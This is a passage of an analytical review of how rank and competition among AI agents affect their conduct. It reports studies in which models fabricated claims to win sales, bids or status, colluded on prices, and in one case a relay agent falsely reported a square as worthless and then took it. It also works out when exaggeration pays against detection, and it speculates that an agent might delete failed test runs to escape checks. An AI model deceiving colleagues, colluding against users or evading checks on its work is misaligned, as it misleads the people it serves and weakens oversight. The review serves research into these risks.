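Both findings can be true because upvotes accumulate. Suppose 10,000 agents use a platform for 12 days, and each day a different agent, picked at random, gets every upvote. By the end, the Gini coefficient for total upvotes is about 0.999, although no agent has led for more than a day. An early arrival can therefore have a huge upvote total without having any lasting influence.

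Accounts also differ on what the influential agents do. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) describes a rigid hierarchy in which influence gathers around agents that provide useful services to the rest. If so, the hierarchy looks more like a division of labour than a contest for prestige. But many agents barely interact. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) reports Williams and Ferdinand's finding that agents returned one another's attention far less than users of Reddit and Bluesky do, which suggests that they mostly broadcast.

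Humans may also be responsible for much of what looks like social behaviour among the agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that some bypassed the platform's checks to run spam campaigns. About half of the 1.4 million posts analysed in *Mind Viruses* (2026) mentioned a single digital token that spammers were promoting. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. An agent that campaigns for followers on Moltbook may therefore be seeking status only because its owner told it to, or because someone else is using its account.

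## How competition for standing could produce deception

An agent on Moltbook can get upvotes for false posts as well as true ones. A similar problem arises in teams of coding agents that rank their members. The agents can't directly observe how good a colleague is, only its reports, test results and past patches, so an agent can rise either by doing better work or by making its work look better than it is.

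### When exaggeration pays

For an agent that cares only about the outcome, exaggerating its results pays if:

gain from higher rank > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that leading the team is worth 20 points to an agent. If exaggerating would win it the leadership and the penalty for getting caught is 50 points, the agent gains on average by exaggerating whenever the chance of detection is below 40%. If an agent that gets caught also loses the leadership, the threshold falls to about 29%.

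False accusations make deterrence harder. If the team wrongly punishes honest agents 10% of the time, those agents lose an average of 5 points. Exaggerating then benefits an agent until the chance of detection reaches 50%, because only the extra risk of punishment deters it.

An agent's rank may also affect how likely its deception is to be caught. Suppose teammates would catch a newcomer's exaggeration half the time but a leader's only a fifth of the time, because they trust the leader and check its work less. If an agent loses 50 points when caught, the expected penalty is 25 points for the newcomer and 10 for the leader. If exaggerating would gain either of them 20 points, only the leader could expect to come out ahead.

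### A contest that leaves the order unchanged

Competition can make everyone's reports less reliable even if nobody rises. Suppose three agents report how often their patches work, and each can add 15 points to its success rate without getting caught:

| Agent | Real success rate | Claims if only B exaggerates | Claims if all exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| B | 70% | 85% | 85% |
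| C | 60% | 60% | 75% |

B can overtake A by exaggerating, and A can retake first place by doing the same. Once all three exaggerate, they are back in their original order. But anyone who believes A's report will expect 5% of its patches to fail, when 20% do. If A alone went back to reporting 80%, it would fall behind B.

If everyone knew that claims were 15 points too high, they could subtract 15 and lose no information. But they would then treat an honest newcomer with a 75% success rate as if it had a 60% rate, so honesty would lower its rank. The correction also fails if agents exaggerate by different amounts or if their claims reach the maximum. If each agent could add 40 points, all three would claim 100%, and their reports would no longer show which was best.

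### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and three tasks:

- **Sales:** write a pitch for an electronics product from its Amazon description.
- **Elections:** write a short campaign speech from a congressional candidate's biography.
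- **Social media:** write a post about a news article that will get as many likes as possible.

The researchers instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini then played 20 audience members with different personas, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each audience member commented on both versions and picked one. In rejection fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model to produce the version most of the audience had picked. In another method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

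GPT-4o judged the results. It looked for sales pitches that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under US consumer law. For populism, it looked for charged phrases such as "take back". For disinformation, it checked whether a text contained any number missing from the source. This test misses false claims that don't involve numbers, but it catches some small distortions, such as a post that put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78.

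El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In the elections task, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

These pairs are misleading. The gains are percentage points above an even split in contests against the untrained model. The sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. The election figures mix Llama's votes with Qwen's disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures all come from the same trained model. Matching each gain with the same model's deception gives a more mixed picture:

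| Task and measure | Model and training | Win rate | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
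| Elections, disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times. Two of the checks flagged the same number of pitches before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the other one. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won hardly any more customers.

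The social media result is much stronger for Qwen, whose posts with invented numbers rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. But Llama also became more popular on social media while inventing fewer numbers, so a model can appeal more to this audience without becoming less accurate.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, while election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. With this audience, text feedback raised Llama's rate of misrepresentation from 2.44% to 3.58%, a larger increase than the headline 14.0%. This strengthens the evidence for more deceptive sales pitches, though the numbers are still small.

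GPT-4o's judgements are another source of uncertainty. People checked 20 examples for each kind of harm and agreed with GPT-4o on 16 to 18 of them. When a test flags only 2% of pitches, even a low rate of false alarms could account for most of the flagged pitches, and 20 examples are too few to rule this out.

Training with text feedback also made Llama's pitches more persuasive to people. In 925 choices between pitches from before and after the training, people preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time. This doesn't show that false claims persuaded them.

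As a control, El and Zou could have trained the same models on versions picked at random, to see how much of the change came from the audience's choices and how much from further training of any kind.

The simulated customers also saw only the pitches, so they couldn't check a claim against the product description. Because exaggeration had effectively no chance of being detected, it would be worthwhile for even a small gain. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might spot fabrications and penalise them.

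The models competed for an audience's approval, and winning gave them no standing among other agents. The experiment therefore can't show that an agent would deceive its colleagues to rise above them. However, it suggests that training coding agents on ratings from their colleagues could make their reports misleading even if the agents don't care about status.

Training on profit seems to have a similar effect. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over goods such as rice and soap. When they trained Qwen3 8B to maximise its profit, it got better deals but became less honest. When they trained buyer and seller together, the pair's combined gains fell below those of the untrained agents.

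Untrained models misled each other too, but they didn't seem to profit from it. When only the seller knew both sides' price limits, it usually misled the buyer about its own limit, yet the buyer got the better deal. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 playing both roles, the buyer took about 70% of the available gains. A model's deception therefore isn't always a sign that it has worked out what it stands to gain.

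### Overstating ability to win work

Bidding for a contract is closer to a contest for standing, because a bidder has to look more capable than its rival. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, private descriptions of their abilities, costs and limits. The models then bid for work in 50 scenarios. GPT-4o played both a client, who saw only the bids, and an auditor, who could compare the bids with the private descriptions.

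The agents were neither allowed nor forbidden to deceive. Even so, between 84% and 94% of single-round sessions contained at least one falsehood, depending on the model. The agents won only 2% to 10% of the time.

Ying and colleagues then let each agent reflect on a session and rewrite its strategy. Win rates rose to between 20% and 48%, and deception increased. The researchers conclude that agents learn to win by lying better, but their figures don't establish this. Qwen's win rate rose from 8% to 44%, while its false claims per session rose only from 3.62 to 3.74. Its lies may have become more convincing, but its bids may also have improved in other ways.

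Agents told to favour honest strategies could also win, and Gemini won every time. But Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session with this guidance and fewer than four without guidance, so winning under it doesn't show that an agent won honestly. Ying and colleagues interpret the increase as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, even though the measure counts deceptive claims.

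Asking agents about their own conduct might raise the chance of detecting deception. Agents that had revised their strategies freely or with guidance to be honest admitted to deception in every case the auditor had found. With guidance to deceive, Gemini and Qwen did not admit to it in about 30% of cases. But the agents faced no penalty here for admitting a lie. An agent that would lose its rank by confessing might be less forthcoming.

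The bidding agents also never had to do the work they won. In a lasting team, an agent that claimed to know a programming language would soon have to write code in it.

### Do penalties keep agents honest?

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a reputation that agents could lose. Language models wrote product listings in a simulated marketplace, where a higher star rating brought more sales. Each model saw only some of a product's true features. The researchers counted any feature the model added as a fabrication if the product's full record didn't support it.

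Models told to be honest still had fabrication rates of 63% to 80% when under pressure to compete. Some of these fabrications may have been bad guesses rather than lies, since the models didn't know all the true features. But fabrication persuaded other models. Given a choice between an honest listing and one with a single invented feature, Gemma 3 27B picked the embellished listing 80% of the time, and GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so at least 95% of the time. If agents judge their colleagues' reports in the same way, exaggerating could raise an agent's rank substantially.

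The marketplace couldn't check claims directly, so it had to rely on complaints, some of which were mistaken. Yang and colleagues designed this penalty:

loss of reputation = c × (1 + λ × reputation) × excess complaints

Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. To protect honest sellers from false accusations, complaints count as excess only above the level an honest seller might get by mistake, about 7.5% in the experiment. With λ at about 3.6, a seller with a reputation of 1 loses 4.6 times as much as a seller with a reputation of 0 for the same excess complaints.

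The higher penalty compensates for weaker scrutiny. The researchers assume that misled buyers complain less often about trusted sellers, by about the same factor of 4.6, so the expected penalty for lying stays roughly constant as a seller's reputation improves. The assumption is plausible, but they did not test it.

The penalty alone hardly changed what the models wrote. Warning them of it reduced fabrication by GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini to 48% and 43% when they were under pressure to win, but left Gemma at 81% and Llama 3.3 70B at 72%. Fabrication dropped sharply only when a seller whose rating had fallen also received a note telling it to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have hurt them. With this note in memory, Llama's rate fell to 20% and Gemma's to 16%.

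Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest. But they also report that showing the note in every round made sellers honest even when lying carried no penalty. The note may work as a hint to behave honestly.

The models were also poor at calculating how much they could lie without being penalized. When told to stay just under that limit, they lied too much and lost their reputations. The exaggeration condition therefore better predicts which habits training will reward than what a current model will do in a given situation. A penalty that an agent ignores during a task could still discourage deception if it counted against the agent in training.

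### The evidence cited for deception

Barkett writes that researchers have already observed agents that "develop deceptive strategies to outcompete peers", and cites *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). That paper doesn't report any deception. Its agents moved around a grid and could not send messages. They had no ranks and earned reward only for what they collected or caught.

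In one of the paper's two games, two agents gathered apples and could fire a beam at each other. Two hits temporarily removed a rival from the game. This earned no reward in itself but left the attacker alone with the apples. The agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also attacked more, since the benefit of removing a rival came later.

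In the other game, two wolves chased prey and could earn a bonus by catching it together. They learned to cooperate more when the bonus was larger.

The apple game is good evidence that competition over resources can lead agents to attack one another even when they get no reward for attacking. That makes it relevant to sabotage and dominance, but it isn't evidence of deception, because the agents shoot their rivals openly.

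### Would status-conscious agents resist correction?

Barkett also suggests that models that care about status may resist interventions that threaten it. The thesis doesn't test this. Its closest result is that the senior label made GPT-4.1 nano revise its ratings less often.

Sticking to an answer is very different from resisting control. A lead coding agent that rejects a junior agent's bug report may be stubborn, but it might still let an operator replace its patch, take away its title or retrain it. An agent that resisted control would try to prevent these changes, for example by hiding the bug from the operator or restoring its patch after it was replaced.

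In Barkett's experiment, nobody overruled a model or tried to change it. The senior model may simply have been following its instructions, which Barkett calls "a form of alignment success".

The thesis supports the claim by comparing it with goal misgeneralisation, but an agent can pursue the wrong goal without defending it. For example, an agent that has learned to seek high ratings instead of writing good code might do nothing to stop a developer from retraining it. To resist, it would have to realise that retraining threatens its rank, have some way to interfere, and expect to gain more from interfering than it risks.

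Deception could give an agent a more immediate reason to interfere with checks on its work. An agent that has exaggerated its record benefits from anything that makes its colleagues less likely to find out. If being caught carries a 50-point penalty, reducing the chance of detection from 50% to 20% lowers its expected loss by 15 points. The agent might delete failed test runs or persuade the team that checking its work is a waste of time. Either would be harder to notice than a refusal to obey an operator.

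A proper test of whether an agent values status for its own sake would give it a leading role and then correct it in three ways: changing its work but not its position, taking away its title but not its control of the team's resources, and taking away that control but not its title. If the agent resisted only when it lost control of resources, it would probably be protecting its ability to finish the task. If it resisted losing only its title, that would be much better evidence that it cared about status itself.

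## How rank affects collusion and group error

Rank can cause harm even when no agent seeks status. A recognised leader makes it easier for agents to settle on a joint plan, including one that hurts the people they serve. Agents that follow a leader also stop checking one another's work, so one agent's mistake can spread to the whole group.

### When agents keep to a collusive deal

Collusion is coordination among agents that benefits them at the expense of those they serve or affect. The usual example is a group of sellers that keep prices high instead of undercutting one another. Many different high prices would benefit them all, but only if they pick the same one. If they recognise a leader, they can copy its price. The coordinators in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face solved a similar problem when they assigned agents to separate lanes.

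The sellers then have to keep to the deal, although each could earn more for a while by breaking it. Suppose a seller earns 10 points a round under the deal and 15 in the round when it undercuts the others. They retaliate by cutting their own prices for good, so it earns 5 in every round after that. Its patience is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a point next round is worth to it compared with a point now. Keeping to the deal pays if:

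patience ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

Here the threshold is (15 − 10) / (15 − 5) = 0.5. A seller that undercuts gains 5 points now and loses 5 in every later round. At a patience of 0.5, the later losses are together worth 5 points today, the same as the gain.

A leader may take more than an equal share, leaving a low-ranked member with, say, only 8 points a round. The patience that member needs to keep to the deal then rises to (15 − 8) / (15 − 5) = 0.7. If every member's patience is 0.6, they would all keep to an equal deal, but the low-ranked member would break this one. Hierarchy can therefore make a deal less stable, even though it helps agents agree on a plan.

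A dominant leader might get around this by punishing defectors harshly. If the low-ranked member expected to earn nothing after breaking the deal, its threshold would fall to 7/15, or about 0.47, and it would accept its smaller share.

### Collusion in small groups

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines 15 simulated settings for collusion and other group failures. The models it names, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old.

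In the market setting, three sellers offered identical goods that cost 10 to make. In each of ten rounds, they posted prices and short public messages, and the seller with the lowest price won the sale. No prompt mentioned collusion. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more.

| Prompt | Collusive runs |
|---|---|
| Rules and profit goal only | 1 of 5 |
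| With advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| With the same advice and a patient persona | 3 of 5 |

The patient persona seems to fit the formula, since more patient sellers should find it easier to collude. But the advice about long-term returns should also have made collusion easier, and it didn't. With only five runs per prompt, a gap as large as three runs to none would arise by chance about one time in six.

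The sellers started as equals, and no lasting leader emerged in the runs that Huang and colleagues describe in detail. In one run, a seller would try a higher price and the others would match it. The researchers call this a leader-follower dynamic, but the leader changed, with A1 leading the move to 13 and A3 the move to 15. Leading was also costly, because a seller that raises its price alone sells nothing that round.

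In another run, A1 proposed a price of 15 in the first round and the others replied "I agree". The paper describes the moves as simultaneous, but the others seem to have read A1's message before posting their own. If so, speaking first was enough to make A1 the leader.

Position mattered more in a setting where three agents, A, B and C, queued for one computer. Each had a job with a six-hour block and a four-hour block, but there were only 20 cheap hours and no agent could afford either block at the full price. After finishing a block, an agent could send another to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A sent C to the front. Sending B there would have changed nothing, because B was already next. When C then did the same for A, the two of them used all 20 cheap hours and B finished neither block.

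Huang and colleagues count this as a failure, but the original order would have completed fewer jobs. If all three agents had run their first blocks, they would have used 18 of the 20 hours and nobody could have finished. The alliance completed two jobs, the most possible in that time. When the researchers charged $80 for each use of the power, collusion became less attractive and the alliance ended early, but only A finished.

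### A price leader that earned less

Sellers can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that earlier pricing programs often needed long training and that competitors could exploit them. Language models can start from written instructions, which makes them more plausible as real pricing agents.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran 220 simulated markets, each with four sellers and 200 rounds. The sellers used small versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek with reasoning turned off or to its lowest setting. They saw the prices from the last 20 rounds but only their own sales and profits. Lee measured collusion on a scale where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means the profits of a perfect cartel:

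| Models in the market | Average collusion score |
|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 |
| GPT only | −0.15 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 |
| All four | 0.02 |

GPT's negative score doesn't mean that it competed hard. In most of its runs, prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

Gemini acted as a price leader, although no ranks had been assigned. It opened at 3.00 in every run, higher than the other models' averages, and pairings that included it tended to settle at higher prices. Its partners then charged slightly less and took more of the sales. When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and scored 0.59 on the collusion scale, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and scored 0.87. Gemini also earned less than Claude when the two shared a market, so it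 did worse than both of the other models that colluded.

This kind of leadership doesn't require status. The sellers saw one another only as firms A to D and were not told that any firm was more capable. Gemini's high opening price may simply have given the market a higher starting point. Lee could test whether rank has an additional effect by labelling a randomly chosen firm the "market leader".

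Fear of retaliation probably wasn't what kept prices high either. A seller in these markets earned 0.20 a round at the cartel price, 0.34 if it alone undercut to 1.50, and 0.08 under competition. With these profits, the formula gives a threshold discount factor of about 0.54, but it assumes that rivals retaliate. After round 30, Gemini lowered its price in the round following only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude did so following 18%. Against rivals this passive, even a patient seller would probably have earned more by undercutting than by keeping to the cartel price.

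The models seem to have kept prices high mainly because they stopped changing them. In four of the Gemini-only markets, prices froze at 3.00 and each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit, yet the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Inertia could also explain why Gemini accepted a smaller share, even though under the formula this should have weakened the deal. A more capable model might notice that it could earn more by cutting its price.

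The evidence for the ranking of the models' earnings is stronger than the evidence for an effect of mixing them. The gap in profit was statistically significant in all six pairings. None of the seven differences between mixed markets and single-model markets of the same models remained significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons.

### How following a leader spreads mistakes

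Suppose five agents vote on whether a patch is safe. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when three, four or all five agents are right:

0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

If five agents are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If four of them always copy a leader who is no better than they are, the group is right only 70% of the time. Even partial copying loses most of the accuracy gained by voting: if each follower copies the leader half the time and thinks for itself otherwise, the group is right about 73% of the time.

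Following a leader can still make sense if the leader is much more accurate than the followers. With four followers who are each right 70% of the time, copying the leader beats a majority vote among all five only if the leader is right more than about 89% of the time.

The calculation overstates the loss for agents that already tend to make the same mistakes. Five copies of one model might all misjudge the same patches. If their mistakes were identical, a vote would be right only 70% of the time even without a leader, because their judgments would not be independent.

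Huang and colleagues found their largest effect of rank in a medical setting. Five agents handled a pneumonia case in sequence. One recommended the treatment in the guidelines, and the next, a biased senior clinician, recommended a worse one. An auditor and a summariser then settled the plan. When their prompts didn't mention the clinician's standing, the group chose the guideline treatment in all ten runs. When the prompts called the clinician highly experienced, it chose the worse treatment in all ten, although the prompts also warned that authorities can be wrong.

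This effect is far larger than the few points by which high rank raised compliance in the conversations described earlier. But the runs in each condition repeated the same clinical inputs, so they are weak evidence of how often agents would defer in other cases. In one log, the summariser wrote of "my clinical gestalt" and "my experience" as if it were the senior clinician, so it may have copied its colleague's report without weighing it.

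Agents also followed majorities that had no special rank. In a news-checking setting, seven agents searched popular sources and three checked specialist ones. The popular sources supported a false story about a new battery, and the agent that summarised the discussion declared it true in six of ten runs. The summariser may have treated the seven agents as independent sources even though they had read similar coverage.

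Even an agent with the final say can give in to a majority, whether the majority is right or wrong. Huang and colleagues had a moderator decide how to fix an overheating phone. Seven analysts relied on customer reviews and wanted to slow the processor down, while three engineers had found the software bug that was the real cause. The moderator started on the engineers' side but ended on the analysts' side in all four runs. When the engineers were in the majority and the moderator started on the analysts' side, it switched to the right answer in three of four runs.

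A privileged position can also let an agent control what others know. In another setting, one drone relayed information about a map to a second drone that couldn't see it. Over eight runs, 72 of its 128 reports were false. In one round, the relay reported that the most valuable square was worthless and then took it for itself. The team lost nothing in that round because the other drone took the second-best square, but the relay got the higher individual score.

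### Which remedies helped?

Huang and colleagues told five agents competing for computing power to put the system's limits first. This improved results, but the agents still asked for too much. The researchers also conclude that warnings against collusion are often insufficient, although none of the three prompts in their market setting contained such a warning.

*Institutional AI* (2026) provides a more direct test. According to Lee, it compared pairs of sellers under no rules, under a prompt prohibiting collusion, and under an external enforcement system. Enforcement reduced collusion, but the prompt did not.

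Monitoring may also help. In ten runs by Huang and colleagues using GPT-4o mini, one agent never passed a secret number to another while a third agent blocked messages that contained numbers. This is only weak evidence that monitoring would work on newer models, which may be much better at inventing a code.

Huang and colleagues also improved some groups by giving one agent a larger role. Three agents had to plan a festival despite conflicting cultural rules, while a fourth summarised their positions. When the fourth agent also proposed compromises, all three runs reached agreement and maintained it. Without its proposals, only one run reached the agreement threshold, and only intermittently. The agent that proposed the compromises also scored the group's agreement, so it was partly evaluating its own performance.

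### Do teams work better with a leader?

The case for hierarchy is that someone has to divide the work and recognise who knows best. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* that teams without a fixed structure fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of what their expertise should have allowed, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse. These teams would have benefited from more deference, provided it went to the right agent.

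The same tendency to compromise made it harder for a malicious member to mislead the teams. A team that always obeys its expert benefits from everything the expert knows, but it has little protection if someone gives the expert's title to the wrong agent.

A leader can also contribute by combining other agents' work. *How to Train a Leader* (2025) trained one model to lead a team of three others, and the leader did better than the team. It generally did best when it saw the agents' full responses rather than just their reasoning or their final answers. In the voting example, by contrast, the followers contributed nothing of their own. But the leader in this study was specially trained, so its advantage doesn't show that appointing an ordinary agent as leader would help.

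Direct comparisons of flat and hierarchical teams don't always favour hierarchy. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) found that flat teams consistently beat hierarchical ones on reasoning tasks, especially those with several steps. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, naming a chief executive made little difference.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) calls the evidence on agent teams contradictory and gives one reason. Researchers often compare whole systems, so the prompts, roles and tools change along with the hierarchy. A team with a manager may do better because its prompts are clearer, or worse because its members can't talk freely.

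Whether a leader helps probably also depends on the task. When Huang and colleagues had a central agent divide up a market report, the writers duplicated less work if they saw only their own assignments than if they also saw the client's request. A leader helps here because the agents need to do different things, but when they all have to judge the same question, the group benefits from their thinking separately.

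A team could therefore let a leader assign the work but have every agent record its judgement before seeing the leader's. In the voting example, this would preserve the 84% accuracy. It would not prevent collusion, because the leader could still coordinate harmful work in the same way it coordinates useful work.

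## How status markers could entrench discrimination

An agent's rank usually applies only within one team. But if rank depends on a marker that many agents or people share, such as gender, accent, a credential or a model's brand, those with a low-status marker can end up at the bottom of every team they join.

Status markers can entrench discrimination through a feedback loop. Suppose a lead agent manages two equally good coding agents but expects more from the one that runs on a famous model. It assigns that agent more patches, so that agent completes more, and the lead agent takes the longer list of successes as proof that the famous model is better. A graduate on a jury benefits from the same loop when other jurors expect more from them, give them more chances to speak, and then take their larger contribution as proof of ability.

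### A head start that doesn't fade

The Pólya urn is a simple model of this loop. An urn contains balls of two colours. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely next time. In the coding team, each ball stands for a success on an agent's record, and the lead agent hands out tasks in proportion to those records:

P(A gets the next task) = A's record / (A's record + B's record)

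Suppose the marker gives A a starting record of 2, against 1 for B. Both agents succeed equally often, and failures leave the records unchanged. The next success belongs to A with probability 2/3, which raises A's share of the total to 3/4. It belongs to B with probability 1/3, which lowers A's share to 2/4. On average, A's share is then:

2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 2/4 = 2/3

Later successes also leave the average unchanged, so A can expect two-thirds of the work indefinitely, although B is just as good.

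In any one team, A's share eventually settles at a level that depends on chance. The probability that it settles below x is x², so A ends up ahead of B 75% of the time and gets more than nine-tenths of the work 19% of the time. A longer record in the same ratio makes the outcome more certain. If the record starts at 20 to 10, A's expected share is still two-thirds, but A ends up ahead 97% of the time.

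Luck would create a leader even without the marker. If both agents started with a record of 1, whichever came out ahead would get 75% of the work on average. If the marker made the starting records 2 and 1, the leader's average share would still be 75%, so the marker changes only who is likely to lead. The favoured kind of agent would lead about 75 of 100 teams with the marker, compared with about 50 without it.

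Stronger than proportional reinforcement leads to a more extreme outcome. In *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback*, Oliveira and Spencer describe a process in which the chance of getting the next ball depends on the record raised to a power p. The shares even out if p is below 1, but one side eventually gets every new ball if p is above 1. With p = 2, agent A would have a 4/5 chance of getting the first task and about an 88% chance of eventually taking over all the work. Stronger reinforcement may be closer to how a real lead agent would behave, since it has little reason to give a third of its tasks to an agent it thinks is worse.

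Assigning work in large batches can also affect how it ends up divided. *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) shows that each bin keeps a substantial share of the balls if every ball in a batch independently chooses a bin with probability proportional to the bin's current share. The paper contrasts this with a similar model in which the whole batch goes to one bin, as when a company gives a month's work to a single AI model.

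A lead agent could escape the loop by comparing success rates instead of totals, because both agents succeed equally often. But it would first have to give B enough tasks to measure B's success rate.

### Stereotypes that start with luck

Early bad luck can stop decision-makers from learning that two groups are equally able. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) models firms that hire one after another, each trying only to fill its own vacancy. If the first few hires make one group look worse than it is, later firms may avoid that group and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) gives a similar explanation for some human stereotypes.

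In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models fall into this trap. Each model filled 40 jobs in a fictional city. Every vacancy had one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and the model learned immediately whether its choice had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success at every job, but the models didn't know this.

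The jobs fell into four types, represented by doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. The researchers' stratification index is 0 if each group's jobs are spread evenly over the four types and 2 if each group does only one type. The last column below converts the index into the number of job types over which an even spread would give the same score:

| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification | Equivalent number of job types |
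|---|---|---|
| Fair random assignment | 0.25 | 3.4 |
| Human participants | 0.84 | 2.2 |
| Frontier models, average | 1.39 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 1.1 |

Newer and larger models sorted the groups more sharply than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4's score was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. On standard bias tests, by contrast, newer models do better.

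A model lost nothing in the game by repeating whatever had worked first, because everyone had a 90% success rate and any way of assigning the jobs would produce about 36 successes. When Wu and colleagues cut the success rate to 10%, the models had more reason to experiment, and stratification fell, though in most cases it still exceeded the level of random assignment. Raising the randomness of the models' outputs hardly helped. The most reliable remedy was to make diversity an explicit part of the goal.

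Repeating the game shows whether a bias was there beforehand. A bias that was already in the model should give the same group the same jobs in every run, while one created by early luck should make different groups the doctors in different runs. Wu and colleagues measured how much each group's jobs varied between runs, which averaged 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people. They conclude that the models mostly learned their biases during the game.

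Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception. When it answered directly, it scored only 0.30 for variation, while a model that sorted the groups as sharply by chance alone would score about 0.7. It may have had a prior association with the invented names or the order in which they appeared.

Guo and Xu (2025), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, studied a similar process among agents that did the work themselves. The agents were identical, had numbers for names and had an 80% chance of success at every task. At first, the program assigned tasks at random. In some experiments, a boss agent then took over and assigned them based on the agents' history. At the end, the agents wrote evaluations of one another, and the researchers used these to infer which jobs each agent was thought to suit.

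Within a single run, agents became strongly associated with particular jobs. These associations nearly disappeared when averaged over many runs, as expected if they arose by chance. Guo and Xu then replaced the numbers with short descriptions of age, gender and appearance, and the associations remained after averaging. "Andrew He", a 28-year-old man with glasses, scored 0.52 for data scientist, although his description mentioned no qualifications.

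The boss made the associations stronger, raising the index of role stereotyping from about 0.7 to about 0.9. If this index uses the study's four job categories, an agent's most common category accounted for about half of its associations without the boss and 65% with the boss. But these numbers are hard to judge without knowing what chance alone would produce. An agent that has done only a few random tasks will often have done one kind more than the others, and a colleague who mentions this is not necessarily prejudiced. A language model also searched the records for stereotypes, but it found them in 98% to 100% of runs with and without a boss, so this check could hardly detect a difference.

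### Biases that models bring with them

AI agents were found to discriminate before language-model agents existed. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained reinforcement-learning agents to choose partners for a shared task. The agents relied on easily visible features that correlated with being a good partner, instead of the features that made a partner good. They discriminated less when the training population was less biased and when they had recurrent neural networks, which can retain information over time. But every design tested remained substantially biased after training in a biased population.

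Language models bring associations from human text, but these don't always favour the groups that have had higher status among people. Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, gave agents personas such as "woman" or "Asian" and measured how often another agent, with no persona, came round to their view. In the persuasion test, the researchers wrote none of the arguments themselves but had models generate them in advance, so that agents with different personas used the same words. The table shows how often each persona persuaded the other agent:

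| Model | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.4% | 77.5% | 76.3% | 78.7% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.6% | 47.5% | 40.2% | 42.8% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 79.2% | 79.4% | 75.4% |

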